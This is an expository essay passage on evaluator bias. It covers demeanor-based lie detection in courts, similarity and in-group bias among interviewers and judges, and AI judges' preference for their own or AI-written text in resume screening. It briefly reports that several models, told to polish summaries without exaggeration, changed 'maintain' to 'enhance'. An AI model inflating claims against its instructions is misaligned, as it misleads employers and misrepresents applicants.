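Demeanor is also hard to interpret when the speaker comes from another culture. The leading English discussion is in an asylum case, *SS (Sri Lanka) v The Secretary of State for The Home Department* (2018). The appeal concerned the delay between a hearing and the written decision, so it mattered whether the tribunal judge needed a fresh memory of how the applicant had looked and sounded. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, by suesspiciousminds, reproduces the passage on demeanor, written by Leggatt, then a Court of Appeal judge. Leggatt quoted an earlier judge, Lord Bingham, who had asked whether a foreign witness's anger at being accused of lying is a liar's bluster or an honest person's response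 to an insult. Bingham had no answer, because a court can't interpret such behavior without knowing what is normal for that person.

An interpreter makes this even harder, because the tribunal hears the interpreter's tone and choice of words, and may see the applicant's expressions before or after the words they go with. The applicant's lawyer argued that immigration judges learn to read people of different nationalities through long experience. Leggatt replied that having seen many Tamil witnesses gives a court judge no special insight into whether the next one is honest. The research on professional lie-catchers supports him, since experience did not make them more accurate. But his argument about culture rests on reasoning and judicial experience, not on data about how often tribunals wrongly disbelieve asylum applicants.

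Observers can also misread people who have suffered trauma. Leonetti (2023), in *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma*, examines cases in which an unusual reaction to trauma counted as evidence of guilt, and argues that juries should not consider demeanor at all. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025) argue that jurors may convict defendants because they "look like criminals", which lets members of dominant groups penalize others for failing to appear innocent. They propose a new rule of evidence and revised jury instructions.

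### How courts have responded

Wellborn concluded in 1991 that the law's premise about demeanor was wrong and that courts should reconsider the rules that depend on it. English judges have moved some way in this direction. Lord Bingham listed five methods of appraising a witness's evidence and put demeanor last, as 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* recounts. In *SS (Sri Lanka)*, Leggatt wrote that giving demeanor significant weight leads to judgments that at best have no rational basis and at worst reflect prejudice. He recommended checking whether testimony is consistent with other evidence, the witness's earlier statements and known or probable facts. The tribunal judge in that case had done this and disbelieved the applicant because his account had many inconsistencies.

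This test can also lead a tribunal to disbelieve an honest applicant. A mistranslated date looks like an inconsistency, and a tribunal that knows little about a country may find true events there implausible. The test is still better than reading faces because an applicant can answer such a finding, for instance by pointing out the translation error, whereas he has no good answer to a complaint that he seemed evasive.

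Other English judges still give demeanor a role. In a 2021 family case, the Court of Appeal held that the impression a witness makes can properly count when documents are unlikely to settle the facts. The High Court took a similar position in a 2024 case against a London hospital. According to Parklane Plowden's *He said, she said*, decisions should not rest solely on demeanor, but it "retains a place" in the overall assessment. Before his 2022 speech, Leggatt polled about 200 people at a legal conference, and 85 percent agreed that demeanor may offer important information about honesty. He also compared two Family Court judgments from the same month, each about whether a father had injured his baby. One judge reminded herself that it is unsafe to draw inferences from demeanor, while the other seems to have relied substantially on her impression that the father was honest.

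In Canada, the majority in *N.S.* rejected a fixed rule. If a witness sincerely believes that she must wear the niqab, the court asks whether wearing it would create a serious risk to a fair trial, and whether another arrangement could avoid that risk. If none can, she must remove it only when the benefits of doing so outweigh the harm, which includes discouraging other women from reporting crimes. Two justices would have banned the niqab throughout criminal trials. Justice Abella, who dissented, would have let the witness keep it on unless her face was directly relevant, such as when her identity is in dispute. The court sent the case back to the judge at the preliminary inquiry. LEAF, a women's legal organization that intervened in the case, objected that the decision relied on tradition instead of evidence.

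Researchers in Canada, the UK and the Netherlands later tested the court's assumption. Observers were slightly better at judging speakers who wore a niqab than speakers with bare heads. Leggatt notes that critics have questioned how the study was run, but its main result fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that people judge about as well from sound alone as from sound and picture together.

### High stakes and the other uses of live testimony

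Defenders of demeanor can reply that laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about a film has little to fear, while a defendant may go to prison, and fear might make the signs of lying stronger. DePaulo and colleagues found more pronounced cues when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake. Bond and DePaulo found that, in 20 experiments that varied motivation directly, observers were slightly better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated. Across the whole body of research, however, accuracy was nearly the same for motivated speakers (53.9 percent) as for unmotivated ones (53.4 percent).

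Motivation also made speakers look less honest. Observers who watched silent video believed unmotivated speakers 54 percent of the time and motivated ones 47 percent. High stakes can therefore count against an honest witness who fears not being believed. Experimenters cannot threaten volunteers with prison, so it remains uncertain how accurately observers judge honesty in the most serious cases.

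A second reply is that trials include things that experiments leave out, such as cross-examination and jury deliberation. Wellborn doubts that these make demeanor more useful. Hostile questions distress honest people too, and suspicious observers may mistake the distress for guilt. Psychologists call this the Othello error, after the character who misreads his wife's despair when he accuses her of infidelity. In a 1979 experiment on honest mistakes, researchers staged a theft in front of 127 people, one at a time, and asked each to identify the thief from photographs. Mock jurors then watched the cross-examination of 24 witnesses who had identified the thief correctly and 18 who had not. They believed the mistaken witnesses as often as the accurate ones, and relied mainly on how confident the witness seemed. Later studies confirmed the result.

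The Canadian argument about sudden changes in manner has slightly more support. Observers who had already seen a speaker were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for observers who had not. Knowing how a person usually behaves seems to help, but a gain of four percentage points is far too small to justify confidence in a verdict.

The best defense of live testimony doesn't depend on demeanor. Leggatt himself wrote in *SS (Sri Lanka)* that oral evidence is valuable because skilled questioning can expose inconsistencies in a false story. Appeal courts now also give other reasons for deferring to trial judges: trial judges have more opportunity to absorb the details of the evidence, rehearing every case would be expensive, and the parties expect the trial to settle the facts. A court can therefore keep live witnesses and cross-examination while giving very little weight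 to a witness's demeanor.

### Evaluators that score manner

A score for manner measures a real quality that some jobs require. An employer hiring a tour guide has good reason to care whether an applicant speaks clearly and warmly. But it is a mistake to treat the same score as evidence of honesty, or of competence at work that doesn't involve speaking to people. Using more evaluators doesn't correct this mistake, because they may all share the same impression.

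This also affects how developers should train and test AI evaluators, including systems marketed as lie or emotion detectors. A model that perfectly predicted human credibility ratings would be right about as often as the human raters, who are right 54 percent of the time in experiments of this kind. Its developer could report excellent agreement with those raters even though the model was nearly useless for detecting lies. A proper test compares the model's verdicts with what actually happened, and separately measures how often it rates honest people as dishonest when they are autistic or speak through an interpreter.

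According to Bond and DePaulo's figures, an evaluator who gets only a transcript, without the face or voice, loses little or no accuracy. But part of a person's manner remains in the words. Levine's observers took uncertain wording as one sign of dishonesty, and a transcript preserves every "I think" and "maybe". An AI evaluator that rewards fluent, confident prose could therefore penalize a hesitant witness without seeing or hearing her.

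Even when an AI evaluator judges demeanor no worse than people do, its verdict should have little influence. If the other evidence leaves a 50 percent chance that a witness is lying, an ordinary observer's impression that she is lying raises that chance only to about 55 percent.

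## Similarity between evaluator and evaluated in hiring and in court

Similarity between an evaluator and the person evaluated can also affect the evaluation. Psychologists call people's tendency to like those who share their attitudes, background or manner "similarity-attraction". The effect is easy to produce in a laboratory, but its influence on who gets a job or who goes to prison is harder to measure. Results there range from large effects to none, and sometimes the effect is reversed.

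### A stranger made to agree

The psychologist Donn Byrne developed the standard experiment on similarity and liking in the 1960s. Participants fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes. Later, the experimenter shows each participant a questionnaire supposedly completed by a stranger. The experimenter has in fact written the answers to match the participant's own on a chosen share of the items, and asks how much the participant likes the stranger. Because the experimenter sets the level of agreement, charm or good looks can't explain the result.

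*Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes* reports an early experiment of this kind. The experimenters told students that the study was about how accurately people judge others. Each student learned about another undergraduate of the same sex and rated that person's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. The students also rated how much they liked the person and how willing they were to work together. The experimenters measured attraction by adding only these last two ratings, each on a seven-point scale, so scores could range from 2 to 14.

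Across many such studies, liking for another person rose roughly linearly with the share of attitudes in common. Ten more percentage points of agreement added about as much liking when the two people shared few attitudes as when they shared nearly all of them.

A related experiment connected liking someone with rating their work highly. Participants watched a stranger perform a task in which wrong answers supposedly brought an electric shock. The stranger was working with the experimenters and performed identically for everyone, but participants who believed the stranger shared their attitudes rated the performance higher. Tests of AI judges have the same form when they keep an answer constant and change only the judge.

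Participants in these experiments know almost nothing about the stranger except the stranger's attitudes, which probably makes attitudes matter more than they would in life. When two critics ran the experiment face to face, participants responded to whether the stranger seemed to like them, and attitudes made no difference. A later replication used a wider range of agreement and found that both attitudes and seeming to be liked mattered.

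Montoya, Horton and Kirchner reviewed 313 laboratory and field studies in 2008 and separated actual similarity from perceived similarity, meaning how alike people think they are. Actual similarity correlated with liking at 0.47 and perceived similarity at 0.39. But the effect of actual similarity was strongest when people never met, weaker after a short meeting, and no longer statistically significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted liking in all three situations. In a speed-dating study, people spent four minutes with each of about twelve possible partners, and their interest was related to how similar they felt to the other person but not to how similar their questionnaire answers were. It is uncertain whether feeling similar causes liking, because people may also decide that they resemble someone they already like.

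Researchers disagree about why similarity attracts. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) uses 240 laboratory studies to compare two explanations. Byrne thought that people enjoy having their views confirmed and so come to like whoever confirms them. The other explanation is that people treat a shared attitude as information. Someone who considers her own views sensible will infer that anyone who shares them is sensible too. The effect was larger for attitudes that were important to the participants, which is consistent with both explanations. The difference matters for evaluators because an interviewer who treats similarity as information will believe she has found a better candidate, and telling her to put her feelings aside won't change that belief.

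### Cultural matching at elite firms

If similarity matters anywhere at work, it should matter in job interviews, which are short meetings between strangers. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) conducted 120 interviews with people who hire for elite investment banks, law firms and management consultancies, and took part in a hiring committee as an observer. These firms recruit at prestigious universities and first screen applicants, usually by grades and extracurricular activities. Applicants who pass meet one or two employees for 20 to 45 minutes, and those who do well have another three to six interviews in a row. The interviewers are bankers, lawyers and consultants with minimal training in interviewing. They may end up working closely with the people they choose, often for more than 65 hours a week.

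Rivera found that these employers wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and style of self-presentation. She calls this cultural matching. Employers often cared more about shared culture than about who would be most productive. Law firms leave the most room for cultural matching because their interviews consist entirely of informal conversation, while consulting firms also give candidates a business problem that takes 20 to 30 minutes. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals*, more than 70 percent of the law-firm evaluators in Rivera's study named fit as their top criterion.

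Rivera chose elite firms partly because their applicants have already passed through selective universities and differ little on paper. She acknowledges that this may magnify the importance of culture. A weak preference can decide the outcome when candidates are nearly equal, as in pairwise comparisons by AI judges. Interviews with employers can show what they look for and how they justify it but, unlike experiments, can't show how many offers would have gone to someone else if the job interviewer had had different hobbies.

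Sharing the interviewer's sex or race has a much less consistent effect. Rivera reports that hiring studies have found positive effects, negative effects and none. This may be because sex and race are poor indicators of the similarities people notice. Two women may have different values, experiences and tastes, and a male interviewer who grew up in the same town as a female applicant may feel closer to her than to another male applicant. Rivera also cites evidence that perceived similarity matters more than actual similarity, both in hiring decisions and in how much people like each other.

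Evaluators also favor ideas similar to their own. Rivera describes a study by the sociologist Michèle Lamont in which scholars who awarded prestigious fellowships were more likely to recommend proposals on topics close to their own research. The scholars' task was closer to an AI judge's than an interviewer's is, because they were evaluating written work.

### When similarity is evidence of fit

Employers can reply that similarity is sometimes a good reason to hire. Suppose a careful bookkeeper interviews two applicants to replace her and prefers the one who is as careful as she is. A careless interviewer with good judgment would make the same choice, because the job requires care. But if she prefers an applicant because they both sail, that is a poor reason, since sailing has little to do with bookkeeping. Preferring similar people is therefore a bias only to the extent that the traits they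 share with the interviewer don't predict good work.

Many traits are neither clearly relevant to the job, like carefulness, nor clearly irrelevant, like an interest in sailing. A consultant who spends long weeks in a small team has some reason to want colleagues who are easy to talk to, and shared tastes make conversation easier. But the firm can get that benefit from any group of people who get along, and if it always hires people who resemble the current staff, it will never learn whether others would have done as well.

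Following people after the decision gives better evidence than arguing about which traits are relevant. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Indian loan officers, who offered more credit to clients who shared their last name. Repayment rates rose, when they should have fallen if the officers had simply lowered their standards for these clients. The officers may have been better at judging people from their own community, or the clients may have felt a stronger duty to repay one of their own. The bank gained in both cases, but a reliable client from another community lost out if her loan officer couldn't see that she was reliable.

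An employer could run the same check by comparing the later performance of hires whom interviewers saw as similar to themselves with that of other hires. If interviewers held similar candidates to a lower standard, those hires should perform worse on average. The employer would need a measure of performance other than the interviewers' own reviews, because a manager who hired someone for being like him may also rate her work highly for the same reason.

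### What random assignment makes possible

Courts provide a cleaner test, because many assign cases by rules that neither side can manipulate. Economists use these rules to measure in-group bias, which is better treatment of people from the evaluator's own ethnic, gender or social group. If chance decides which judge hears a case, the defendants before different kinds of judges will be similar on average, so a difference in outcomes must come from the judges. Without such rules, comparisons can mislead. For example, Muslim judges in India might sit more often in regions with many Muslims, where crimes and acquittal rates might also be different.

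Indian courts come close to assigning judges at random. Ash and colleagues explain that the police station and the charge together determine the courtroom, so all murder charges from one station go to the same room. Judges rotate through the courtrooms every few months, and delays make the date of the first hearing hard to predict, so defendants have almost no way to choose their judge. The researchers compared people who faced the same charge in the same court in the same month but came before different judges. They also checked that women were no more likely than men to get a female judge, and that Muslims were no more likely than others to get a Muslim one.

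For two groups, A and B, the bias is a difference between two differences:

in-group bias = (A's acquittal rate before A judges − A's rate before B judges) − (B's rate before A judges − B's rate before B judges)

Suppose female judges acquit 20 percent of women and 18 percent of men, while male judges acquit 19 percent of women and 17 percent of men. Women are acquitted more often than men, and female judges are more lenient, but the in-group bias is zero because female judges acquit both women and men one percentage point more often than male judges do. If male judges acquit 19 percent of men instead, a female judge raises the acquittal rate for women by one point and lowers it for men by one point, so the bias is two points. Żatuchin's own-model premium for AI judges uses the same logic. It removes the writer's general appeal and the judge's general leaning, leaving only the effect of the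 match between them.

The formula can't detect a prejudice that everyone shares. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges all treated Muslims equally badly, the result would be zero. It also doesn't identify the motive. Ash and colleagues give the example of female judges who are lenient toward defendants with children. If female defendants are more likely than male defendants to have children, this leniency will look like a preference for women.

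### Large effects in Israel and Florida

The best-known result comes from Israeli small claims courts between 2000 and 2004, years of violent conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. In *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, Shayo and Zussman (2011) used the effectively random assignment of cases to Arab and Jewish judges. Both groups of judges favored litigants from their own group, despite a strong professional norm against discrimination, and the bias was larger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year. Ash and colleagues estimate religious bias during Ramadan at about two percentage points, and put the Israeli effect at roughly ten times that.

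The bias generally persisted after the violence subsided. *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (Shayo and Zussman, 2017) examined decisions from 2007 to 2010 and found that bias remained higher in places that had suffered more violence. The judges' personal exposure to violence did not appear to be the reason.

Juries can show a similar effect. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) examines trials in Florida. Because lawyers there can reject potential jurors, and so partly choose the jury, the study looks at the jury pool, the larger group from which jurors come. The pool's racial makeup varies by chance from day to day. Juries from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one black member, the gap disappeared.

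A 16-point gap alone would not prove bias, because the evidence against black and white defendants might differ. But differences in evidence make it much harder to explain why the gap disappears when the pool includes a black person, since that person's presence doesn't change the evidence. The black member of the pool did not have to serve on the jury for the gap to disappear. Lawyers who use a rejection on one person must accept someone else, so the pool can affect the verdict through the jurors who remain.

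### Harsher on their own group

Some court judges treat defendants from their own group more harshly. Depew, Eren and Mocan (2017) studied juvenile cases in Louisiana, which were also randomly assigned to judges. According to Ash and colleagues, young defendants whose judge was from their own group received longer sentences and were more likely to go into custody.

In *Judging Disparities*, Ash and Marangon (2024) examined why judges in Wisconsin's criminal courts might treat defendants from their own group differently. They compared defendants with similar charges and a similar predicted risk of reoffending. The evidence of in-group bias was mixed on average, and if anything, Black judges were harsher on Black defendants. The researchers considered three explanations: a judge might prefer members of his own group, know better which of them are likely to reoffend, or punish them more severely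 because he thinks their crimes damage the group's reputation. The decisions supported the second and third explanations. Similarity can therefore make a judge either more lenient or harsher, depending on how he interprets it.

### Five million cases in India

Ash and colleagues' study is especially valuable because it covers more than five million criminal cases, from 2010 to 2018, and small samples can easily produce large effects by chance. The court records did not list religion or gender, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from names, with about 97 percent accuracy. They could not infer caste reliably, so they used a shared last name as a rough substitute for shared caste.

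The table shows how much a match between court judge and defendant changed the chance of acquittal, in percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error. The overall acquittal rate was about 18 percent. The last five rows show how much larger or smaller the effect was in certain cases than in others.

| What judge and defendant share | Cases | Effect on acquittal |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | All | 0.0 (± 0.4) |
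| Religion | All | +0.2 (± 0.4) |
| Last name | All | −0.1 (± 0.2) |
| Gender | Victim of the other gender | −0.6 (± 1.0) |
| Religion | Victim of another religion | +0.7 (± 1.6) |
| Gender | Crimes against women | −0.9 (± 1.4) |
| Religion | Decided during Ramadan | +1.9 (± 2.0) |
| Last name | Rare last names | +3.3 (± 2.9) |

In the full sample of Indian cases, sharing a gender, religion or last name with the judge made essentially no difference. Similar studies elsewhere had found effects of 5 to 20 points, but these data rule out effects larger than about 0.6 points for gender and religion. Half of the cases ended before a different judge than the one they started with, which could have diluted a bias, but the results were the same when the researchers kept only the cases that stayed with the first judge.

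The Ramadan effect could be chance, particularly as the researchers tested several special situations. The abstract of the published article by Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) no longer mentions it and describes the effects of shared gender and religion as zero even where identity should be prominent. It still includes the effect of sharing a rare last name. A shared rare name often indicates the same caste or even the same family, whereas two people called Kumar or Singh may have nothing else in common. The bias may therefore be large for the few defendants it affects, but it hardly changes the national figures.

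### The missing null results

India may differ from Israel and the United States, or the earlier studies may have exaggerated the effect. To examine this, Ash and colleagues collected nine earlier, similarly designed studies of judges, prosecutors and juries. The studies with the least precise estimates reported the largest effects, and many results were only just statistically significant. This pattern suggests that researchers abandoned studies that found no effect, or that journals rejected them. Since first posting their paper, Ash and colleagues have heard from more than one researcher who gave up such a project after early results suggested no effect.

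They then estimated that the average would have been 0.046 standard deviations, rather than 0.24, if all the missing studies had been published. For an outcome as common as acquittal in India, that is a drop from about nine percentage points to under two. Nine studies are too few for a precise correction, and an average over such different places means little for any one of them. Israeli courts may really have had a large bias in a violent period. But the published studies are a poor basis for assuming that judges everywhere favor their own group. The largest of the nine, with 250,000 cases from Texas, found no gender bias and only a marginal racial one.

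Findings from India may not hold in other lower-income countries. *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender* (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021) found that Kenyan judges favored defendants of their own gender and of their own ethnic group.

### An average of zero with biased judges

A court system can be neutral on average even if many of its judges are biased. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, reanalyzed the Indian cases and estimated each judge's religious bias separately. The advantage of sharing the judge's religion was 7.5 percentage points greater with a judge three-quarters of the way up the scale of bias than with one a quarter of the way up in the same court. This difference is 45 percent of the average acquittal rate. Some judges favored defendants of their own religion and others favored defendants of another, so their biases cancel out in the national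 average.

An estimate for one judge is less reliable than an average over millions of cases, but other results in the study suggest that much of the variation is real. Judges who experienced riots between Hindus and Muslims near their court during their first five years of service later acquitted defendants of their own religion 17.5 percent more often. Riots later in a career had no significant effect. Early riots also had no such effect on judges who worked with colleagues of another religion at the time, particularly colleagues of the same gender or a similar age. The courts post new judges to places more or less at random, so the judges who experienced riots were probably not different to begin with.

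A judge's bias also appeared to influence colleagues. When a judge with a strong preference for his own religion joined a court, the judges already there became 3.2 points less likely to acquit defendants of other religions, and the effect lasted more than a year. The judges decide their cases alone, so the influence must have come through ordinary contact at work. It was concentrated in courts with eight judges or fewer and among judges of the same gender. The harm may be limited, however, because the newcomers did not make neutral judges biased. The only judges who changed had previously favored the other religion, and they moved toward equal treatment.

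### When group membership matters

The usual explanation for these differences is salience, meaning how prominent group membership is in the evaluator's mind. This fits the effects of nearby terrorism in Israel and early riots in India, and Ash and colleagues suggest that race is exceptionally salient in American courts. But Indian judges showed no gender bias in cases of crimes against women, even though gender ought to be salient in a trial for sexual assault. The explanation is also circular if researchers infer salience from the bias itself, so they need to measure it separately, as Shayo and Zussman did by counting terrorist attacks.

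Bias also requires discretion. Evaluators can't favor anyone when a rule fixes the outcome, and judges have little room to do so when the evidence is overwhelming. The law firms Rivera studied gave evaluators a great deal of discretion because they asked only for a conversation. But discretion is not enough to produce bias, since Indian judges decide without juries and still showed none on average. Ash and colleagues point out that these judges gain nothing personally from an acquittal or a conviction, whereas in an election one side must lose. When an election worker from a minority was assigned by chance to an Indian polling station, the count there shifted substantially toward the minority.

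The kind of case may matter for the same reason. In a small claims dispute, a court judge who sympathizes with one private party has to decide against another, whereas in a criminal case the defendant's opponent is the state. Differences in class and education between a judge and a poor defendant may also outweigh a shared religion.

Grading is the human task closest to the work of an AI judge. Ash and colleagues compare their result to a study of Indian teachers by Hanna and Linden, which found no evidence that teachers who graded exams were hostile to pupils of another caste. Like court judges, the teachers earned the same whatever marks they gave, and they had far higher status than the pupils. People's group loyalties may therefore have relatively little influence when they read written work for a flat salary.

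### How far the comparison with AI judges goes

People and AI evaluators both sometimes favor what resembles them, but researchers have measured different kinds of resemblance in each. Studies of people have looked at attitudes, hobbies, religion, race and gender, while studies of AI evaluators have mostly looked at wording, layout, length and ways of reasoning. No experiment has shown that the two preferences have a common cause, and several findings suggest that they don't.

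People respond mainly to the similarity they perceive, and actual similarity may make little difference once they know each other. By contrast, the AI judges in Li and colleagues' experiments favored models trained on their text although they couldn't identify those models' answers. The "own selection" labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment are a closer parallel to human in-group bias, because their effect depended on a belief about group membership, as a court judge's preference does when he notices a defendant's name.

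Similarity also affects accuracy differently in human evaluators and AI judges. The Indian loan officers may have assessed clients from their own community better than other clients, and the Wisconsin judges seem to have known more about defendants from their own group. Resemblance tends to make AI judges less accurate. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges accept other models' mistakes when they make the same mistakes themselves. Human experts can share blind spots with colleagues too, but the tests of AI judges showed no gain in knowledge to offset this.

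Many of the human causes have no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model has not lived through a riot in its first years of work and has no group whose reputation a defendant could damage. Some AI judges mark their own work down, as Grok 4.3 did with its story plans, but there is no reason to attribute this to the motive that Ash and Marangon propose for judges in Wisconsin.

The two fields are most alike in that averages can hide differences between evaluators. Chae and colleagues' AI judges showed almost no average preference for their own plans, yet they differed substantially from one another, as Indian court judges do. India has tens of thousands of court judges with different leanings, so whether a defendant gets an unsympathetic one is a matter of luck. But if an employer screens every applicant with one model, the same preference applies to all of them, and applicants who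 apply elsewhere may be screened by the same model again. A small preference in a widely used AI evaluator could therefore affect more people than a large one in a single court judge.

Researchers could narrow the gap between the two fields by testing people on the kind of resemblance they study in AI judges. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* hints that people may also favor text like their own, since its human raters favored human answers to health questions more strongly than the AI judges favored answers from their own families. A better experiment would measure each reader's prose style, then have readers and AI judges rate the same equally good texts, some close to that style and some far from it. If people also gave higher ratings to prose like their own, human and AI evaluators would share a preference for familiar text.

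## Whether resume screeners favor resumes written by AI

An AI screener's preference for a certain style of prose could keep an applicant from getting a job. Xu and colleagues had models compare their own resume summaries with ones that people had written unaided, and found that the larger models usually chose their own.

### A new summary for an old resume

The experiment began with 2,484 anonymized resumes from LiveCareer.com, a resume-building website. Real job seekers in 24 occupations, from chefs to engineers, had written them before language models were in wide use. Xu and colleagues kept the 2,245 that had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. They chose the summary because its wording varies most, while the lists of jobs and degrees mostly state facts.

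Nine language models then each wrote a replacement for every summary. They worked from the rest of the resume, without the applicant's summary, and wrote between about 30 and 80 words. Each model then compared two summaries of the same person, one by the applicant and one by the model itself, in random order. The prompt described the model as a resume screener and instructed it to choose which candidate's resume was stronger, based on relevance, skills and experience. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

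The judge saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the resume or a job description. Xu and colleagues left out the rest of the resume because it was identical for both versions, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the wording. But an employer's screening tool would normally read the whole resume and compare it with a job description. The experiment therefore measures how a model reacts to one paragraph when it has no other information about the candidate.

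### What a gap of 82 percent means

Each result is the gap between two selection rates. The model must choose one summary from each pair, so the two rates add up to 100 percent, and a gap of 82 points means that the model picks its own version 91 percent of the time and the applicant's 9 percent. Xu and colleagues, like much of the press coverage, describe such a gap as the model being "82% more likely" to choose its own text. Taken literally, that would mean a split of about 65 to 35, a much weaker preference than they found.

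Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, by between 26 and 98 points. At 98 points, the applicant's version wins once in a hundred comparisons. The researchers then adjusted for measurable features of the text with a regression of the form

log odds that the model's own version wins = β + the effect of differences in measured features

The features include word count, the share of long words, pronouns, emotional tone, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the resume. The number β is the preference that remains when the two summaries are equal on all of these, and it converts into a gap as follows:

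gap = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305. Since e^2.305 is about 10, the model would choose its own version ten times as often as an equally good human one, a gap of 9/11, or 82 percent. Six of the nine models had adjusted gaps between 67 and 82 percent.

These figures differ a little between versions of the study. The conference abstract that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gave a range of 68 to 92 percent, and another version gave 68 to 88 percent. The latest range has a lower maximum, but even its minimum means that the model's version wins five times out of six.

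The three smallest models showed much less preference. The gap was 28 percent for Mistral 7B and 12 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.2 1B chose the applicant's summary about half the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to a style like their own. But the smallest models may also have been choosing at random, which would hide any preference.

### Summaries that contain more facts

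The two summaries differed in content as well as wording. In one published example, the applicant's summary mentioned wanting a customer service job, being friendly and analytical, and being able to resolve network problems. The models could draw on the whole resume, and GPT-4o's version mentioned fluency in English and Twi, skill with Microsoft Office, a university degree, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. A judge that sees only these two summaries and must pick the stronger candidate on skills and experience has good reason to choose GPT-4o's version.

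The way the dataset was made may also have put the human summaries at a disadvantage. In the sample resume that the researchers print, a bank teller hopes to gain experience "within the chosen work ." with a space before the period, as if a word had dropped out, and preferring a version without that gap would not be bias.

Xu and colleagues ran a second test that deals with much of this problem. Each model polished the applicant's own summary instead of writing one from scratch, and was told to keep every claim and add no new skills, roles or achievements. This is also closer to what many applicants do. The table shows the adjusted gap in both tests and the share of comparisons that the model's own version would win.

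| Judge | Written from scratch: gap | Own version wins | Polished: gap | Own version wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 49% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 89% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 84% | 54% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% | 63% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% | 26% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 56% | 3% | 52% |
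| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | 49% | −6% | 47% |

GPT-4o's gap fell by two-fifths, and Qwen's by about as much. The gaps probably shrank partly because the polished versions could no longer add facts. But polished summaries also contain less of the model's own wording, so any preference for its own style would have less effect. The gap fell much less for the other large models. A preference of 47 to 69 percent for a light edit of the same paragraph is hard to attribute to extra information.

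Even so, some edits changed what applicants claimed. One applicant claimed to be motivated to "maintain customer satisfaction", and four of the models changed "maintain" to "enhance" or "enhancing", despite the instruction not to exaggerate. Like "detail-oriented" in the bookkeeper's summary, the new word could earn the candidate undeserved credit.

### Eighteen annotators

A word-counting program can't detect whether a summary is persuasive or leaves out the applicant's best qualification. Xu and colleagues therefore paid 18 people, recruited through the website Prolific, to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. Each person read 30 pairs, and three people covered each of six comparisons. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even when these people thought the applicant's was better.

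This is the study's best evidence that quality doesn't explain everything, but the test is small. It depends on the cases in which people preferred the human summary, which are only some of each set of 30 pairs. In one comparison between two AI models, the annotators' verdicts put Llama's bias at about 13 points, with a margin of error from −22 to +47. Estimates this imprecise can confirm a very large preference, but they can't distinguish a preference of 50 points from one of 80.

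The annotators and the models also had different tasks. The annotators had a link to the full resume and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. Annotators could therefore spot inflated claims and mark a summary down for them, but the models couldn't check. This difference in information may explain some of the disagreement between people and models. Recruiters might judge the summaries differently from both the models and the annotators, who were Prolific workers.

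The University of Maryland's business school, where Xu is a doctoral candidate, claims more than the data support. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) describes models as preferring their own resumes "despite equivalent quality". The candidates were equivalent because each pair described one person, but the regression and the annotators could only partly establish whether the paragraphs were equally good.

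### Its own text or any AI text

Xu and colleagues tested three of the models against one another to see whether they favored their own text in particular or AI text in general. The results were much weaker and more mixed. A positive figure in this table means the judge favored its own summaries over the rival's.

| Judge | Rival | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +16 |
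| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 |

DeepSeek looks like the most biased judge here, but the other two also liked its summaries. GPT-4o even preferred DeepSeek's summaries over GPT-4o's by a wider margin than DeepSeek did. This suggests that DeepSeek's summaries appealed to all three judges, so its preference for them may not be bias.

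Each pair of models appears in the table twice, once with each model as the judge. If one model writes better summaries, that raises the measured self-preference in one row and lowers it in the other, so averaging all six rows roughly cancels out differences in writing quality. The average self-preference is 16 points before adjustment and about 2 points after it. In the polishing test, the adjusted average is about 4 points. Against human summaries, the same three models had adjusted gaps of 72 to 82 points.

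Most of what Xu and colleagues measured is therefore a preference for AI text over human text. This agrees with the reanalysis of the product, abstract and film experiments, where the extra preference for a model's own text was also about 2 points. If screeners favor AI prose in general, applicants can benefit from almost any AI writing tool, and those who use none are at a disadvantage. Applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses only if screeners favored just their own text.

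### Ten summaries for four places

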